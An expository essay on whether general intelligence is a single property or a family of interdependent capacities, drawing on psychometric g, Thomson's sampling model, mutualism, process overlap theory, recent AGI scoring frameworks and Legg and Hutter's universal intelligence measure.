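# Whether general intelligence is one property or a family of capacities that stand or fall together

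## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the supposed ability to do well across many different kinds of task. Psychologists have studied it for over a century, mostly by giving people batteries of mental tests and summarising the positive correlations among their scores in a single statistical factor called *g*. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine with general intelligence, usually measured against human abilities, though their definitions conflict. Some define intelligence formally, as success in reaching goals across many environments. Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, tie intelligence to a form of life, the shared activities, reactions and needs within which mental concepts have their use.

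People in these fields often talk as if general intelligence were a quantity that a person, animal or machine has more or less of, and so assume that it is one thing. They also talk as if it had parts, such as causal reasoning, world models and long-term planning, which an engineer could add one at a time. In doing so, they assume that a person, animal or machine could have one of the parts without the rest.

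### Two questions with separate answers

Answering one question does not settle the other. A single property can have inseparable aspects, as being a triangle does, because a flat figure with straight sides cannot have three sides without also having three angles. Distinct things can depend on each other, as the heart and lungs do, since neither works for long without the other. A single thing can also support several separable ones. One electricity supply can run a lamp and a radio, and the lamp can fail while the radio keeps playing.

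Writers on AGI often conflate the questions. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) split general intelligence into ten components, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. Each component counts for 10% of a total score, which is 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. They treat the components as distinct, but later describe them as "deeply interdependent" because hard tasks draw on several at once. Advanced mathematics, for example, takes both mathematical ability and on-the-spot reasoning. But a task can require two abilities that don't depend on each other. Getting a piano down a staircase takes strength and balance, and plenty of people have one without the other.

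Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties. They ask for tests that isolate each one, while noting that the faculties overlap and build on one another. These points are compatible, but being able to measure a faculty alone is weak evidence that it can exist alone, since pulse and breathing can also be measured separately even though each depends on the other.

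The two frameworks also group abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues include planning in on-the-spot reasoning, whereas Burnell and colleagues make reasoning a separate faculty and put planning under executive functions, with inhibition and cognitive flexibility. Whether planning and reasoning can vary independently therefore depends partly on how each is defined.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, answered the two questions differently in a single podcast. According to The Decoder's December 2025 report *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he denied that general intelligence exists, since human intelligence is highly specialised. He also described intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan, which closely links two of the supposed parts, prediction and planning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied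 that the human brain is extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His reply addresses whether generality is real but leaves open whether planning needs prediction.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, separates the issues more than most. He tests thirty candidate requirements for necessity (would any general intelligence need it, or do humans merely happen to have it?) and, separately, for independence (does it follow from another item on the list?), and twenty-three remain. Whether or not one accepts the list, the method allows items to be distinct and still all required. It does not follow that the items require each other, just as a bicycle needs both wheels and a chain, but the wheels can spin without the chain.

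### The closed bridge

A woman walks to her sister's house across the river every evening, always by the same footbridge. Tonight she finds a barrier and a notice saying the bridge is closed for a month of repairs. She knows that the downstream path ends at a boatyard with no crossing. The upstream path leads through a wood to a weir with a walkway, but the walkway's gate locks at dusk. She works out what the closure changes, skips her usual stop at the shop, and heads for the weir.

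A capacity is something a person, animal or system can do. The walker seems to have at least three that matter here. A capacity is isolable if it can be present, absent, measured or added while other capacities stay the same. Capacities are interdependent if nothing can have any of them in full without the others.

Her knowledge of where the paths lead is a world model, which is information in any form that lets an agent predict what follows from a given state and action. Hers could be a picture in her head, a list of turnings or something less explicit. *Semantic Communication meets System 2 ML* (2025) records two common uses of the term. One is an internal simulation for predicting outcomes. The other, from engineering, is a set of transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The definition here covers both.

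Causal reasoning is working out what would change if something were altered, as distinct from what tends to go with what. On most evenings an empty footbridge is a sign of rain, because rain keeps people at home. Tonight the bridge is empty because workmen have shut it, and the walker would be foolish to go back for an umbrella. Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention, written do(X = x), and it differs from observing the variable's value:

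- P(rain | bridge empty) is higher than P(rain), since rain empties the bridge.
- P(rain | do(bridge empty)) equals P(rain), since shutting a bridge does nothing to the weather.

The closure does have other effects that causal reasoning should find, such as a busier walkway at the weir. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places these abilities on a ladder with three levels, which *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining. The walker is seeing when she takes an empty bridge as a sign of rain, doing when she works out the effects of the closure, and imagining when she wonders whether she would have been on time had the bridge stayed open. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction in machine learning, between representing statistical dependence and having models that support intervention,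 planning and reasoning.

Long-term planning is choosing present actions to reach a goal that takes many dependent steps. The steps of the detour depend on one another because if she stops at the shop, the gate will be locked and she won't be able to walk down the far bank. The detour takes only a short plan for one evening, but a month of repairs calls for a longer one. For example, she might borrow a bicycle this week so that she has time to use the road bridge once it starts getting dark earlier.

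Her arrival at her sister's door does not by itself show all three capacities. Perhaps the bridge shuts every autumn and she walks to the weir out of habit. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, disputes the common view that imagination, foresight and causal reasoning produce intelligent behaviour while associative learning produces only rigid routines. In her view, innate dispositions and associative learning support flexible behaviour in complex ways, and researchers should study particular mechanisms instead of sorting creatures into intelligent and mechanical. If Halina is right, we cannot tell from a successful detour alone which capacities produced it.

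### Capacity and performance

The opposite mistake is to infer from a failure that the capacity is missing. If the walker is tired tonight, she might perform badly and take the path to the boatyard, but she would still have the ability to find her way.

A person's cognitive performance varies considerably even under controlled conditions. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. On every task, people's performance varied reliably from day to day, beyond the variation within a single session. Not all such variation is random. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* (2023) distinguishes spontaneous fluctuation from structured variation and treats the latter as the kind worth explaining.

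Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A system that rarely plans may be unable to plan, or may plan only when something prompts it to. Claiming that a system has one capacity but lacks another therefore requires repeated trials under varied conditions.

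### Four kinds of link between capacities

When people say that two capacities "go together", they may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

Two abilities may be *correlated across individuals*. For example, walkers who are good at predicting where paths lead may also tend to be good at planning routes. A researcher can find out by testing many walkers on both abilities and computing the correlation.

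The two abilities might vary together because they share a cause. Years of walking in the district might improve both, and a bad night's sleep might harm both. The natural test is to alter the suspected cause, for instance by giving novices a year of practice, and see whether both abilities change.

*Requirement.* One ability may require another, as planning a detour perhaps requires being able to predict where paths lead. The most direct evidence against such a claim is a dissociation, a case in which one ability is lost or absent while another is preserved. A person who plans well but cannot predict would refute the claim that planning requires prediction. The reverse case would refute only the claim that prediction requires planning. A requirement is harder to support, since a failure to find exceptions may only mean that nobody has looked in the right place. A mathematical proof would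 give stronger support, but only for the agents its assumptions cover. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only instance of general intelligence available for study, so an ability that every human planner needs may not be necessary for every possible planner.

Two capacities may be linked by *constitution*, meaning that one is part of what the other consists in. When a walker planning a route works out that the upstream path leads to the weir, that reasoning is part of her planning, not preparation for it. She also needs oxygen to plan, but oxygen is not part of the planning. Deciding whether a link is of this kind requires analysing what exercising the capacity involves and, where possible, examining the mechanism.

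A definition can make one capacity part of another, or a requirement for it, before any research begins. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) defines logical reasoning as accurately predicting the next state of an internal world model after an action, so logical reasoning without a world model is impossible by definition. It also counts planning as an aspect of reasoning. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) likewise treats planning as reasoning toward a goal, and holds that causal reasoning requires mastery of prediction.

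*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues against making a world model a condition of reasoning. It holds that doing so confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, and that much reasoning, for example in formal logic or constraint puzzles, takes place in closed worlds with explicit rules. The distinction is sound, but it is a stronger objection to the claim that a world model is part of reasoning than to the claim that reasoning requires one, since a computation may still need information to work on. And where a puzzle's rules let a solver predict the position after each move, they are already a world model in the broad sense used here, so some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means.

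The commonest slip is from correlation to requirement. Schmiedek and colleagues offer an imaginary case in which two kinds of memory correlate at 0.70 across 100 people. One simple way to get that figure is to write each person's two scores as

A = C + E_A and B = C + E_B,

where C is a shared cause, such as schooling, and E_A and E_B are influences peculiar to each ability. Let the three be independent, with C supplying 70% of the variance in each score. The correlation between A and B is then exactly 0.70. Now wipe out the first ability from outside, do(A = 0). B is still C + E_B, just as before. The correlation was strong and B never needed A.

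One capacity can also require another without the two being correlated. If every walker in a sample predicts well enough to plan any detour, differences in prediction will not correlate with differences in planning, even though the walkers could not plan without predicting.

Schmiedek and colleagues also used real data to compute how each person's nine scores rose and fell together from day to day, and compared that pattern with the usual one across people. The individual patterns differed from one another and differed greatly from the pattern across people, and the *g* factor was much less prominent within persons than between them. So the way abilities correlate across a population is a poor guide to how they are organised in one person. However, the study does not show that the abilities are separable. A person's genes do not change from day to day, and a capacity that is fully in place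 every day does not show up in daily correlations, however much the other abilities rely on it.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and concludes that the abilities reinforce one another. The correlation is well established, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a shared cause alone could produce the same correlation. He has more relevant evidence in studies suggesting that limits on working memory hold back reasoning.

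His main proposal is to replace the plain average used by Hendrycks and colleagues with a family of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily. GPT-5 scores 24% on his combined measure, compared with 57% on theirs. His measure may well be a better way to grade an uneven system, but it does not show that the abilities depend on each other. If anything, GPT-5's scores suggest that they don't, since it has full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage.

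### Four positions

On the first view, general intelligence is a single property, and success at many kinds of task reflects how much of it someone or something has. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, on which all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent.

Others think general intelligence is a set of separable components, and that the term is a convenient name for having enough of them. In keeping with this view, Hendrycks and colleagues score ten components separately and add up the scores.

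A third group sees general intelligence as an interdependent family of real and distinct capacities, none of which anyone can have in full without the others. Fourati leans this way when he writes that reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on durable long-term memory.

The last position is that general intelligence is not a well-formed concept. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that people define generality by human abilities and then cite humans as proof that it exists.

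## What the common factor in human test scores shows

The longest-standing case for a single general intelligence rests on correlations across people. The English psychologist Charles Spearman made it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school he compared the pupils' rankings in four subjects and in music with a test of how small a difference in pitch each of them could hear. Every measure correlated positively with every other:

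| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The evidence was thin, since the table covers only 22 pupils. Spearman put the probable errors at 0.01 to 0.03. By the standard modern formula, a true correlation of 0.6 would come out between about 0.25 and 0.8 in 95% of samples that small. But Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of later studies with the same result and call it perhaps the most replicated in psychology. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold.

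Spearman also argued that errors of measurement make correlations appear weaker than they are. To correct for this, he divided the correlation between two sets of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each set. Among village schoolchildren in Berkshire, rankings of intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55, tests of hearing, sight and touch correlated with one another at 0.25, and the two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. The corrected figure is 0.38/√(0.55 × 0.25), which is slightly more than 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation. A second method gave 1.04 when he combined all three measures of each kind and 0.96 when he combined them two at a time. The results averaged almost exactly 1, and Spearman took that to be the true correlation. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on a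 "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

### How factor analysis extracts *g*

Factor analysis, a technique that grew out of Spearman's work, looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce a table of correlations. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each person's standardised score on test i is

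X_i = λ_i g + e_i,

where g is the person's position on the factor, λ_i is the test's loading (its correlation with the factor), and e_i is everything peculiar to that test, including error. If the e terms are independent of each other and of g, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of vocabulary, reasoning and mental rotation have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then:

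- vocabulary and reasoning correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and rotation correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- reasoning and rotation correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers work in the other direction, calculating loadings from correlations. The vocabulary loading, for example, is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance in the test that the factor accounts for, here 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. That is realistic, since Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) put the usual share at 40–60% in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

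It is no achievement to find a general factor in such data. As Kovacs and Conway stress, an all-positive table of correlations always yields one, as a matter of algebra, whether the test-takers are children or AI systems. Whether one factor is *enough* is an empirical question. If it is, then for any four tests

r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃,

because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. For Spearman's four school subjects the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close for so small a sample. In larger batteries the equalities fail. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly than a single factor allows. Spearman had seen a hint of this himself: when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the corrected correlation was 0.86 instead of 1, so each language had something of its own.

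In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing *g* with a set of uncorrelated "primary mental abilities". That failed too, because the abilities turned out to correlate. The usual compromise today is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has three layers. Narrow abilities such as inductive reasoning are at the bottom. Above them are broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying on earlier knowledge), crystallised ability (using acquired knowledge and skills), visual-spatial ability, retrieval from memory and speed. *g* is at the top and accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten components of AGI on this model.

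The top layer, *g*, is hard to distinguish from fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities in the middle layer. In a review of 14 studies that Kovacs and Conway cite, the two correlated at 0.93 or higher, though most of the studies were too small to show that they differ. Researchers can also usually fit the same data without *g* by letting the broad abilities correlate with one another. This doesn't explain why the abilities correlate, but adding *g* explains it only if *g* corresponds to something real. Conway and colleagues therefore call Cattell–Horn–Carroll an excellent model of how scores vary together, but deny that it is a psychological theory.

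### Four explanations of the same correlations

The simplest explanation is that some property varies from person to person and affects performance on every kind of test. Spearman later suggested that this property was mental energy, and other psychologists have suggested speed of processing, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. If one of these were the cause, the view that general intelligence is a single property would be close to the truth. No candidate has come close to explaining the common factor, *g*. Kovacs and Conway describe the integrity of the brain's white matter as promising, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

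In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores can arise without a common cause. Suppose a mind contains 100 independent elementary processes, which Thomson called bonds, and each test score is the sum of 50 of them drawn at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes. If each process contributes one unit of variance, the scores have a covariance of 25 and a variance of 50 each, so they correlate at 25/50 = 0.5. Yet no process is general, and each could be present or absent without the rest.

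On average, the match with factor analysis is exact. A test that uses n processes out of N behaves as if it had a loading of √(n/N). If three tests draw on 64, 49 and 36 of the 100 processes, their expected correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the same as for the three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The sampling method hardly matters either. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, points out that drawing a fixed number of processes gives nearly the same result as tossing a coin for each, provided there are many.

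Thomson's model lost favour, partly because he never said what the bonds were. Critics also pointed out that some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though a narrow test should draw on few processes. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, though the two tasks should draw on nearly the same processes. These objections count against purely random sampling more than against the general idea of overlap.

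In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed an explanation borrowed from ecology. Suppose some lakes are better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish. An ecologist would not have to look for a general factor of lakes, because the things living in a lake affect one another. On this account, called mutualism, cognitive abilities are like species that help each other to grow:

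dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_(j≠i) M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is a person's level of ability i, a_i is its growth rate, K_i is the limit that the person's own resources set for it, and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. With the first term alone, the ability grows along an S-shaped curve and levels off at K_i. The second term adds help from the other abilities, so growth stops only when x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j.

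The simulation covered 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. The K values, the levels the abilities would reach alone, averaged 3 and were independent of one another. Every M, the strength of the help one ability gives another, was 0.05. An average person's abilities then settle where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x, which gives x = 12, four times the level they would reach alone. The final scores correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well, although the simulation contained no general factor. Switching off the mutual help and making the K values correlate instead, as a common cause would, gave almost the same pattern.

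The correlations appear because each final score is proportional to K_i + 0.2ΣK. K_i, the person's resources for that ability, counts most, but every score also includes a fifth of ΣK, the person's total resources for all sixteen abilities. Two people can therefore have the same high average, one because of exceptional resources for memory and the other because of exceptional resources for language.

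Mutualism is a weak version of the view that general intelligence is a family of interdependent abilities. The abilities are distinct and depend on each other to reach their full level, but any one of them could exist alone, at a level of 3 instead of 12. Fourati infers from the correlations that abilities reinforce each other, and this inference requires mutualism as its mechanism.

In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed process overlap theory, a version of sampling theory that specifies the kinds of process tests sample. Each test item draws on some processes specific to its content, such as spatial ones, and some executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. No single process is common to all items, but many kinds of test draw on executive processes, which produce positive correlations across all tests. Processes specific to one content area add correlations only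 among tests in that area, which is why similar tests form clusters (Burgoyne 2022).

Conway and colleagues give the theory a mathematical form in which a test-taker must meet an item's demands in each domain separately to answer correctly. Say a rotation puzzle makes both spatial and executive demands, and a test-taker has a 0.9 chance of meeting the first and a 0.5 chance of meeting the second. Her chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and even perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 0.5. A strong process can make up for a weak one in the same domain but not in a different one, so weak executive processes limit performance on tests of every kind.

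The bottleneck would explain some findings that a common factor alone does not. *g* accounts for more of the variance in groups with low average scores, where the bottleneck would hold back more people. People's slowest reaction times also predict their *g* better than their fastest ones do, perhaps because slow responses reflect lapses of attention. In one study, the correlation was almost twice as strong for the slowest times.

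Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities, calculated from them as a cost-of-living index is calculated from prices. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016) replies that process overlap theory supports g theory. This argument has some merit. If a small group of executive processes limits performance on almost everything, it explains much of what people expected general intelligence to explain, and the remaining dispute is largely over whether that group is one thing.

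### Telling the explanations apart

Test scores collected on a single occasion will not show which explanation of the common factor is correct. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical demonstration that no statistical test can distinguish the sampling model from the common-factor model, and van der Maas and colleagues found that mutualism and a one-factor model can imply identical correlations. The explanations differ in their predictions about what would happen if someone changed an ability, and in their accounts of how abilities develop.

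If one of the simulated person's sixteen abilities is held at zero from the start, do(x₁ = 0), the other fifteen settle at 10 instead of 12. If a common cause had produced the correlations, the other fifteen would still settle at 12. Nobody could run that experiment on a child, but training one skill is a mild version of it. Such training often fails to improve other skills, which at first sight seems to count against mutualism.

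It is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same simulation, raising one ability's resources by two standard deviations, a very large change, improves each of the others by less than 0.3 standard deviations. A real training study could easily miss an effect of that size. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly argue that changing one variable in a complex system often has little effect.

Following people over time is more promising. If mutualism is right, people with larger vocabularies should improve faster at reasoning, and better reasoners should add vocabulary faster. Researchers tested several hundred adolescents and young adults twice, about a year and a half apart, and found both effects. Mutualism fitted the changes better than a common factor did, and better than the theory that reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning. This is the best direct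 evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities over a short period, and something unmeasured, such as a good school, might have sped up progress in both.

Mutualism also implies that abilities start out uncorrelated. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18, whereas scores from age 11 onwards predicted later ones well. Defenders of a common cause can answer that tests for infants measure the wrong things. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a strong *g* factor in infancy would be a problem for mutualism, and that the best way to refute it would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*.

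Measuring each elementary mental process separately would be the decisive test of Thomson's model. If test scores correlate because the tests share processes, the correlations should vanish when each process is measured on its own, whereas on the mutualist account they would remain. But psychologists have no agreed list of elementary processes to measure.

Process overlap theory has a related difficulty. Conway and colleagues simulated the theory and then reanalysed three earlier datasets, with 243, 234 and 945 people. The structure in their simulation did not match a leading model of executive functions that other researchers had developed from such data. They attribute the mismatch mostly to flaws in the earlier studies' methods, and they may be right, since standard attention tasks measure individual differences poorly. But they also admit that the original theory treated the executive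 system as a black box. Until the theory specifies which processes overlap, it will be hard to use a mismatch like this as evidence against it.

The explanations can also be combined. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full account may need a few especially important processes, processes that strengthen each other during development, and overlap between the tests.

### From a factor to a property

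*g* describes how people differ from one another, which does not by itself identify a mechanism inside one person. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a man called John. The correlations support the claim that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably do better than most at mental rotation, but not that he used his general intelligence to do both. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have abilities and limitations but no *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

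Evidence other than the correlations between test scores casts doubt on a single inner faculty. Brain damage can impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, or the reverse, and Schmiedek and colleagues found *g* much less prominent in one person's day-to-day variation than in differences between people. Average scores have also risen unevenly over time. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid reasoning, have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores have risen only two or three points in half a century. A defender of *g* can attribute all these differences to the specific abilities below it. Kovacs and Conway accept that reply for average differences between the sexes but find it much less convincing for brain damage. The more differences are attributed to specific abilities, the less general ability explains.

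Not all defenders of *g* believe in such a faculty. Arthur Jensen, one of the most prominent, denied that *g* is a mental process. He wrote that observing one person could reveal a process, but that finding a factor required comparing several people. He thought *g* reflected something like the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability as supply voltage affects both a lamp and a radio. On this view, general intelligence is real, but it is not a further ability alongside reasoning and memory, and nobody could add it to a mind as a separate part.

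Whether or not Jensen was right about speed, his distinction shows the need for a model of how cognition works. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue that psychologists need models that also cover how cognition develops and explain why people differ. Researchers can test such a model against a table of correlations, but they can't use the table in its place.

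### Whether *g* is a myth

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of reifying *g*, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Shalizi, who has called *g* a statistical myth, argues more technically that factor analysis is useful for summarising correlations but cannot show where they come from. To demonstrate this, he built a model in the style of Thomson's, with thousands of independent abilities, that produces the patterns others cite as evidence for a general factor. In a passage quoted in *g a statistical myth*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, he says the model is meant only to show that the patterns do not require a single predominant cause, and is not a serious account of how thought works.

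A contributor to that discussion replies that Shalizi's argument would be more compelling if he had a credible theory of thought that didn't rely on *g*. His point about inference doesn't need one, but it is reasonable to expect one from anyone who wants to replace *g* rather than just doubt it. Mutualism and process overlap are attempts to provide such a theory.

Kovacs and Conway have a good answer to critics who suspect that test designers created *g* by keeping only tests that correlate with one another. Working-memory tasks also all correlate positively with one another, even though they came from experimental psychology, where tasks didn't have to correlate to count as valid.

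The usual defence of *g* is that it predicts outcomes. Conway and colleagues list school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life. These predictions show that *g* is not an accident of arithmetic, but a total can predict well without being a cause. A cost-of-living index, for example, helps to predict wage claims, although it only summarises the prices of rent, food and so on. Van der Maas and colleagues accept *g* as a predictor of this kind.

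Genetic evidence gives the defenders more support. Twin studies put the heritability of test scores and of *g* between 0.5 and 0.8. This is compatible with many separate causes, since in the mutualism model sixteen unrelated sets of genes, one for each K, would also make the general factor heritable. The model can also explain why heritability rises with age, because the K values matter more as abilities approach their limits. But Jensen also found that the tests with the highest *g* loadings tend to be the most heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this only by letting the genetic influences on different abilities correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09, and they acknowledge that such correlations undermine the idea behind the model. So the genetic evidence favours at least a small common cause, but not one nearly strong enough to produce *g* alone.

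Studies of other animals help to rule out schooling and familiarity with tests as the whole explanation. Mice that learn one kind of task quickly tend to learn others quickly, and researchers have reported similar results in some birds and primates. But the correlations are mostly weak. Pooled across species, they average about 0.2. If all the tasks had equal loadings, a common factor would then account for about a fifth of the variance, at most half the usual human share. Some of that fifth may have little to do with cognition, since a healthy, hungry and unafraid mouse will probably do better at any task with a food reward. Other researchers compare primate species and find that those which do well on one measure, such as tool use, tend to do well on others. Such a factor describes differences between species, so it is an even poorer guide to how the abilities of a single monkey fit together.

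## Generality as success across many environments

The *g* factor describes how members of a group differ from one another, so it cannot be used to compare a person with a dog or a chess computer. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure meant for all of them. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that ability as an equation.

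### Legg and Hutter's measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards are there because a tester can't explain a task in words to every kind of agent, any more than a psychologist can explain a maze to a rat. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_(μ∈E) 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does next, given everything that has happened so far.
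- E is the set of environments, and μ is any one of them. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could describe. Chance is allowed, as long as a program can compute the odds.
- V_μ^π is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total. This keeps the sums finite without discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, which would limit how far ahead it pays to plan.
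- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it. A long, irregular string usually has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The weights have to be unequal because equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but gives 58 next. Test designers count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

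The weights depend only on an environment's complexity, and a complex environment can be easy. A simulated city with intricate traffic would need a long program, but it would be no challenge if the agent got full reward whatever it did.

Legg and Hutter use the measure to rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess contributes only one small term to the sum. A crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Its score rises again if it can remember one step further back, because it can then master a game that rewards the player only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. Foresight raises the score further. At a playground slide, resting at the bottom brings a small reward each turn, while climbing brings none but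 leads to a much larger reward on the way down. A learner that considers the next two rewards will climb, whereas one that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from an occasional random climb.

In these toy cases an engineer can add memory and foresight one at a time, but the measure depends only on results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine did well in a wide range of environments, they would not care how it worked. Their measure therefore cannot show whether general intelligence is one property. It produces a single number because the formula adds up the results, and the same total could come from one flexible mechanism or from thousands of special ones.

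AIXI, an ideal agent, would achieve the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by 2^(−K), and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can work out K for every environment, so no computer could run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Nobody knows how well a person would score, but Legg and Hutter suggest that the result might not be very high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

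### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game. Agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Weight of maze | Weight of card game | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.7 |

A leads whenever the maze has more than about 55% of the weight. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a one-bit difference in program length can change which agent wins. If the maze's program is one bit shorter than the card game's, the maze counts twice as much as the card game and A wins by 0.67 to 0.53, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1. If it is one bit longer, the card game counts twice as much and B wins by 0.67 to 0.43. Composite AGI scores have the same problem, since giving ten abilities 10% each is also a choice of weights.

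Program length depends on the computer, so Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching reference machines changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. In pure prediction, odd starting weights therefore cause only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects them. But a ten-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

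Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, one can choose a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment that punishes breaking the rule. In that environment, everything goes on as usual while the agent follows the rule, but the first departure means zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses these weights will follow the rule for as long as it expects some modest reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the rule, it never finds out that its actual environment has no such punishment.

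Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the original weights. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter can also keep AIXI the same and change the weights so that it scores badly. For example, they put 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

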